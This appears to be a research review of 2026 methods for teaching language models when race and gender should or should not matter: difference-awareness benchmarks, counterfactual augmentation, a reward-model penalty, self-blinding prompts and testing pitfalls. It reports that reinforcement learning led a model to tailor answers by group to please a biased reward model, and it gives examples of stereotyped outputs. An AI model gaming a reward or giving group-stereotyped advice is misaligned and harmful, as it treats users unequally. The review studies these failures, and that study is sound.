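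GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B scored at least 0.95 on two popular bias tests, but seldom above 0.75 on the new ones. Across ten models, the more capable ones had higher CtxtAware scores but not higher DiffAware scores. Instructions to avoid bias lowered DiffAware scores in nearly every case. For example, one model correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation, but when told to avoid bias, it answered that neither sex was. Instructions to pay more attention to differences raised DiffAware scores but lowered CtxtAware scores.

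The questions about facts are stronger evidence than the questions about values. An answer that no group needs extra recruitment may reflect a different view of affirmative action rather than ignorance of who works where. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people can dispute the values behind these questions, and advise against averaging the eight sets. The instructions to avoid bias had their largest effects on the questions about values.

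In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) suspect that models can recognize relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is simpler. They had ten models decide whether a situation called for equal or different treatment before answering the question. Compared with four other prompting methods, this method gave the highest DiffAware score in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set.

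However, in the first decision, models often gave the same answer to nearly every question in a set. Llama 3 8B chose "different" for at least 98.9 percent of the questions in every set, although it was the correct answer for only half of them. Kimi K2.6, a far larger model, chose it for 98.9 percent of the questions about offensive phrases and 0.05 percent of those about cultural appropriation. A model that always chooses "different" can get a high DiffAware score for that reason alone.

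*DART* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to make this first decision. Before training, Llama 3 8B was right on 11.3 percent of the cases that called for equal treatment, mostly because it treated group differences as relevant in almost every case. After learning from a stronger model's explanations, it was right on 72.6 percent, while its accuracy on the other cases stayed at about 65 percent. Some of the improvement came from giving more usable answers, since 27 percent of the original responses had been refusals or otherwise unusable.

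The training also made some explanations worse. Asked whether a Catholic diocese may prefer Catholics when hiring a director of religious education, the trained model correctly answered yes, but added that Catholics have "superior moral understanding". Pan and his co-authors then trained it again on safer explanations, which reduced such cases by nearly three quarters. That figure may be too optimistic, because the second round of training used the same test questions on which they had found the bad explanations. Stronger evidence comes from 280 open-ended questions about medicine, law, policy and education, on which the share of appropriate answers rose from 39.8 to 77.5 percent.

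### Training on swapped copies

Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) trains a model on copies of existing texts with an attribute swapped, whether or not the attribute is relevant. If an article states that men must register for the draft, the swapped copy states that women must.

CDA can also harm a model's language ability, because many swapped sentences are unlike anything people write. In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) tried to make the sentences more natural. They swapped the gender words in a collection of news commentary, then had Llama 3 8B rewrite each sentence with more context.

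They also removed sentences that might confuse the small models they wanted to train. For each sentence, they sampled several rewordings and grouped those with the same meaning. A sentence whose rewordings varied widely in meaning had high semantic entropy, a measure of uncertainty about meaning. They discarded the 30 percent of sentences with the highest entropy.

The table gives results on StereoSet. The stereotype score is the percentage of cases in which a model prefers a stereotype to its opposite, so 50 is ideal. The language score is the percentage in which it prefers a meaningful sentence to a meaningless one.

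| Training | BERT, stereotype | BERT, language | GPT-2, stereotype | GPT-2, language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 60.0 | 79.9 | 63.2 | 77.5 |
| Plain CDA | 58.6 | 68.4 | 57.3 | 69.6 |
| Context-aware CDA | 57.8 | 78.7 | 56.1 | 75.3 |

The new method recovered most of the language quality that plain CDA had lost. Its further effect on bias was only about one point, on a benchmark that Blodgett and colleagues had criticized for faulty pairs. With BERT, it did better than plain CDA on one of three other gender bias tests, and it did about as well in the remaining comparisons. The researchers did not train a model on rewritten sentences with the original gender words, which would have shown how much the rewriting alone contributed.

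Context-aware CDA therefore addresses unnatural text, but not the question of when gender matters. If a language model is asked to expand the false sentence about women and the draft, it might even invent details to support it. The added context is also an off-target change and could introduce new stereotypes.

### Labeling pairs by relevance

For *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026), Demir, Shen and colleagues, most of them at Meta, first had one language model rewrite real requests from public datasets so that the versions differed only in race (Black or white) or gender (female or male). Another model then sorted the 2,582 pairs by whether the difference should matter, using rules developed with experts.

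| Label | Pairs | Example | Desired answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | 1,737 | Cooking instructions | The same advice |
| Dependent | 379 | Notable female or male filmmakers | Different content |
| Agnostic | 466 | Advice before a blind date | Either approach |

The researchers first trained a small model, Qwen3 4B, only on conversations that didn't mention people. After this training, the model treated groups similarly but was not very helpful. To make it more helpful, they used a common form of reinforcement learning called GRPO. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, a reward model scored them, and training made the answers that scored above the average for that prompt more likely.

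This training made the answers more helpful but widened the gaps between groups. On DiscrimEval, a test of high-stakes decisions, the model trained this way had a larger gap than any model trained with the researchers' remedies. It also became less accurate on Wang and her co-authors' questions that call for equal treatment.

To find out why, the researchers gave the reward model identical answers under both versions of a prompt. When the prompt mentioned a white person instead of a Black one, the model scored answers originally written for the white person 0.33 points higher and those written for the Black person 0.15 points higher. The average, 0.24, is a constant preference for the white prompt. Half the difference, 0.09, is the bonus an answer got for being paired with the prompt it was written for. The corresponding bonus for gender was 0.15.

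GRPO only compares answers to the same prompt, so the constant preference doesn't affect it. The bonus does affect GRPO, because it rewards the model for tailoring its answers to each group even when the group is irrelevant.

### Scoring both answers under one prompt

A simple solution would be to require equal average scores for the two groups. But scores under different prompts are not comparable. A reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt x, one preferred (y⁺) and one rejected (y⁻), by minimizing

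$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^{+}) - r(x, y^{-})\big)$$

where r is the score and σ turns the difference into a probability. Adding 5 to every score under one prompt leaves the difference unchanged, so nothing in this training puts two prompts on the same scale. A score of 7 under one prompt may be better or worse than a 7 under another.

Demir and his co-authors therefore score both sets of answers under each prompt. Before they score an answer under the other person's prompt, a program swaps the group words in it, for instance "Black" for "white", but leaves phrases such as "Black Friday" alone.

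In one of their pairs, a user asks how to help "white grandma" or "black grandma" find a Medicare plan. After ordinary training, the model gave the white grandmother's family general advice. It told the Black grandmother's family that the task "requires culturally competent, patient-centered support" and warned of disparities in care for Black seniors. Swapping the race in that answer would produce a warning about disparities in care for white seniors. Suppose the average scores are as follows (the numbers are invented):

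| Answers | Under the white prompt | Under the Black prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Written for the white grandmother | 7 | 6, after swapping |
| Written for the Black grandmother | 4, after swapping | 7 |

Each group's answers score 7 under that group's own prompt, so comparing those two scores shows no gap. But under the white prompt, the answers written for the white grandmother score 3 points higher than those written for the Black grandmother, and under the Black prompt, the answers written for the Black grandmother score 1 point higher. If the reward model added 2 points to every answer under the white prompt, the first comparison would show a false gap of 2 points, while the gaps within each prompt would still be 3 and 1.

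Let x and x′ be the two prompts, y and y′ the answers written for them, τ the word swap and r̄ an average score. The penalty is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\bar{r}(x,y) - \bar{r}(x,\tau(y'))\big]^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\bar{r}(x',y') - \bar{r}(x',\tau(y))\big]^2$$

which is (3² + 1²)/2 = 5 in the example. To reduce it, training adjusts the reward for each answer. When both gaps are positive, as here, the adjustment favors answers that would also score well for the other grandmother. The usual reward still applies, so the answers also have to be helpful.

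After this training, the model gave both families nearly the same advice. Three language models graded the answers out of 100 on whether the advice, tone and assumed ability would be the same for the other group, and on whether the answer included irrelevant comments about race or gender. For the Medicare pair, the lower of the two grades was 95, compared with 47 after ordinary training. The new method also had the highest average grade of the five methods tested, and its answers to prompts that mentioned nobody were about as helpful as those from ordinary training. But the grades are noisy. Each judge graded an answer without seeing the one it was meant to be compared with, and agreement between judges was only fair after allowing for chance.

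Simpler remedies did not work as well. One trained the model to predict similar next words under both prompts. The model did well on multiple-choice tests, but it described a female change management executive as a champion of gender inclusion and a male one as a general strategist. Another remedy averaged an answer's scores under the two prompts. An answer with scores of 10 and 2 would rank above one with scores of 5 and 5, so the training could still favor tailored answers. After that training, a woman who asked about mortgages was told that women often prefer fixed rates, while a man got a plain comparison.

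To test whether the model could still use race and gender when they mattered, the researchers also trained it on dependent pairs, applying the penalty only to the invariant pairs. Judges rated its answers to dependent prompts about as highly as the starting model's, while ordinary training lowered the ratings. However, the model trained with the penalty correctly answered fewer of the multiple-choice questions that call for a distinction than the one trained without it, and its gap on DiscrimEval was just as large. None of the methods returned the model to the low level of bias it had before reinforcement learning.

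This approach corrects for a biased reward model without requiring the same response to every pair. But it relies on someone labeling each pair correctly, and the Medicare example shows how hard that can be. People seldom mention a grandmother's race without a reason, so a user who does might welcome information about programs for Black seniors. The program that makes the swaps also can't swap names, so the method misses much of what real prompts convey about a person.

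### Asking a model to ignore what it knows

A user who can't retrain a model can still tell it to disregard race and gender. Christian and Mazor (2026) tested such instructions in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, using 65 yes-or-no decisions adapted from DiscrimEval, each with eight combinations of race and gender. They also wrote a blind version of each scenario that used "they" and omitted race and gender.

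The table shows the average distance, in log-odds, between the models' answers and their answers to the blind version. A shift of 1.34 raises an even chance of "yes" to 79 percent.

| Instruction | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only a redacted copy shown after the original | 3.81 | 7.25 |

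Every instruction moved the answers further from the blind ones. This doesn't necessarily mean more discrimination, because the distance also grows when an instruction makes "yes" equally more likely for everyone. The instructions reduced the differences between groups somewhat, and with the redacted copy these differences were no longer significant. But with each of the other three instructions, both models still favored Black people, and in some scenarios an instruction reversed which gender a model favored. Part of the distance may also come from sensitivity to wording, since changing "she" to "they" changes the wording too, and the study had no paraphrase baseline.

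Christian and Mazor then let each model send a prompt to a fresh copy of itself that had not seen the conversation. When told to ignore race and gender, Qwen used this option 30 percent of the time and GPT-4.1 24 percent. The models almost never used it when told only not to discriminate. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender in its prompts, but a third of the prompts it wrote after being told to ignore them still revealed the person's gender through pronouns.

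The researchers got better results when they redacted the scenario correctly themselves and gave the model its copy's answer to the redacted version. Both models usually adopted that answer. Their decisions were then closer to the blind decisions than they were with no instruction, and no group had a significant advantage.

A model can also overrule its copy. In a second experiment, the models judged disputes in which one party was the user, and the copy was not told which. GPT-4.1 followed the copy's verdict 83 percent of the time when that verdict favored the user and 76 percent when it didn't. Because the copy's verdict is recorded, an auditor can see each case where the model departed from it.

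Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *COFT*, apply a similar idea to every word a model writes. Their program runs the original prompt alongside one in which neutral markers replace the sensitive words. If z and z̃ are the scores that the model gives a possible next token under the original and masked prompts, the combined score is

$$\hat{z} = (1 - \lambda)\,z + \lambda\,\tilde{z}$$

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the masking. The program then chooses among the tokens that are likely enough under both the combined scores and the masked prompt. Standard measures of bias fell by 30 to 55 percent across six models, with no meaningful loss of accuracy on reasoning tasks. The method needs no retraining, but it does need the model's scores for every possible token, which many commercial services don't provide.

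Hiding the words that state an attribute leaves other clues, such as the name of a college. Karvonen and Marks edit the race direction inside a model, which can address those clues too but requires access to the model's internals. Both approaches also require someone to decide beforehand whether the attribute is relevant. For example, a copy of the model that isn't told a patient's sex could not take it into account when making a diagnosis.

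### Testing a model that trained on pairs

A model trained on counterfactual pairs usually does well on more pairs of the same kind. Howard and colleagues found that their automatic rewrites were sometimes better training data than human edits, but human edits were better when the test also consisted of human edits. They suggest the reason may simply be that the human edits in training and testing were alike.

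Keeping the test pairs out of training is necessary but does not solve this problem. Demir and his co-authors put all versions of a request in the same part of the data, so that no model was tested on a variant of something it had trained on. But the same process produced all the pairs, using the same few words for race and gender. A model could learn to disregard "Black" and "white" in such prompts and still respond to a name that suggests a person's race.

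Multiple-choice tests can miss problems that appear in a model's written answers. Demir and colleagues found that even the model with ordinary training looked no more biased than the starting model on BBQ, the multiple-choice test of stereotypes, although its written answers had become worse on every measure.

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, found an even larger contrast between formats when they compared Llama 3 70B before and after post-training. When asked directly whether "black" was related to things such as revolvers, the model gave biased answers 50 percent of the time before post-training and 8 percent after. When asked to match "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet", it made the stereotyped match 64 percent of the time before and 91 percent after.

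The researchers conclude that training made the model less likely to represent race, so its safeguards did not apply. In a smaller version of the model, making it represent the two words as races reduced the stereotyped matches from 97 to 71 percent. But a model that treats "black" as a color may match it with a revolver because many guns are black. When names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced the colors, the trained model made the stereotyped match only 38.5 percent of the time. The experiment shows that direct and indirect questions can give very different results, but it is weak evidence that training increased racial bias.

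A model trained on pairs can still be tested fairly with pairs if the test pairs differ from the training pairs in how they signal the group, who wrote them and what kind of answer they require. For a model trained on the words "Black" and "white", a tester could use names, colleges and longer conversations, and compare written advice as well as yes-or-no decisions. The test should also include questions whose correct answer depends on the group, because a model that had learned to ignore race and gender everywhere would have a flip rate of zero on attribute swaps but would wrongly give men and women the same answer about the draft.
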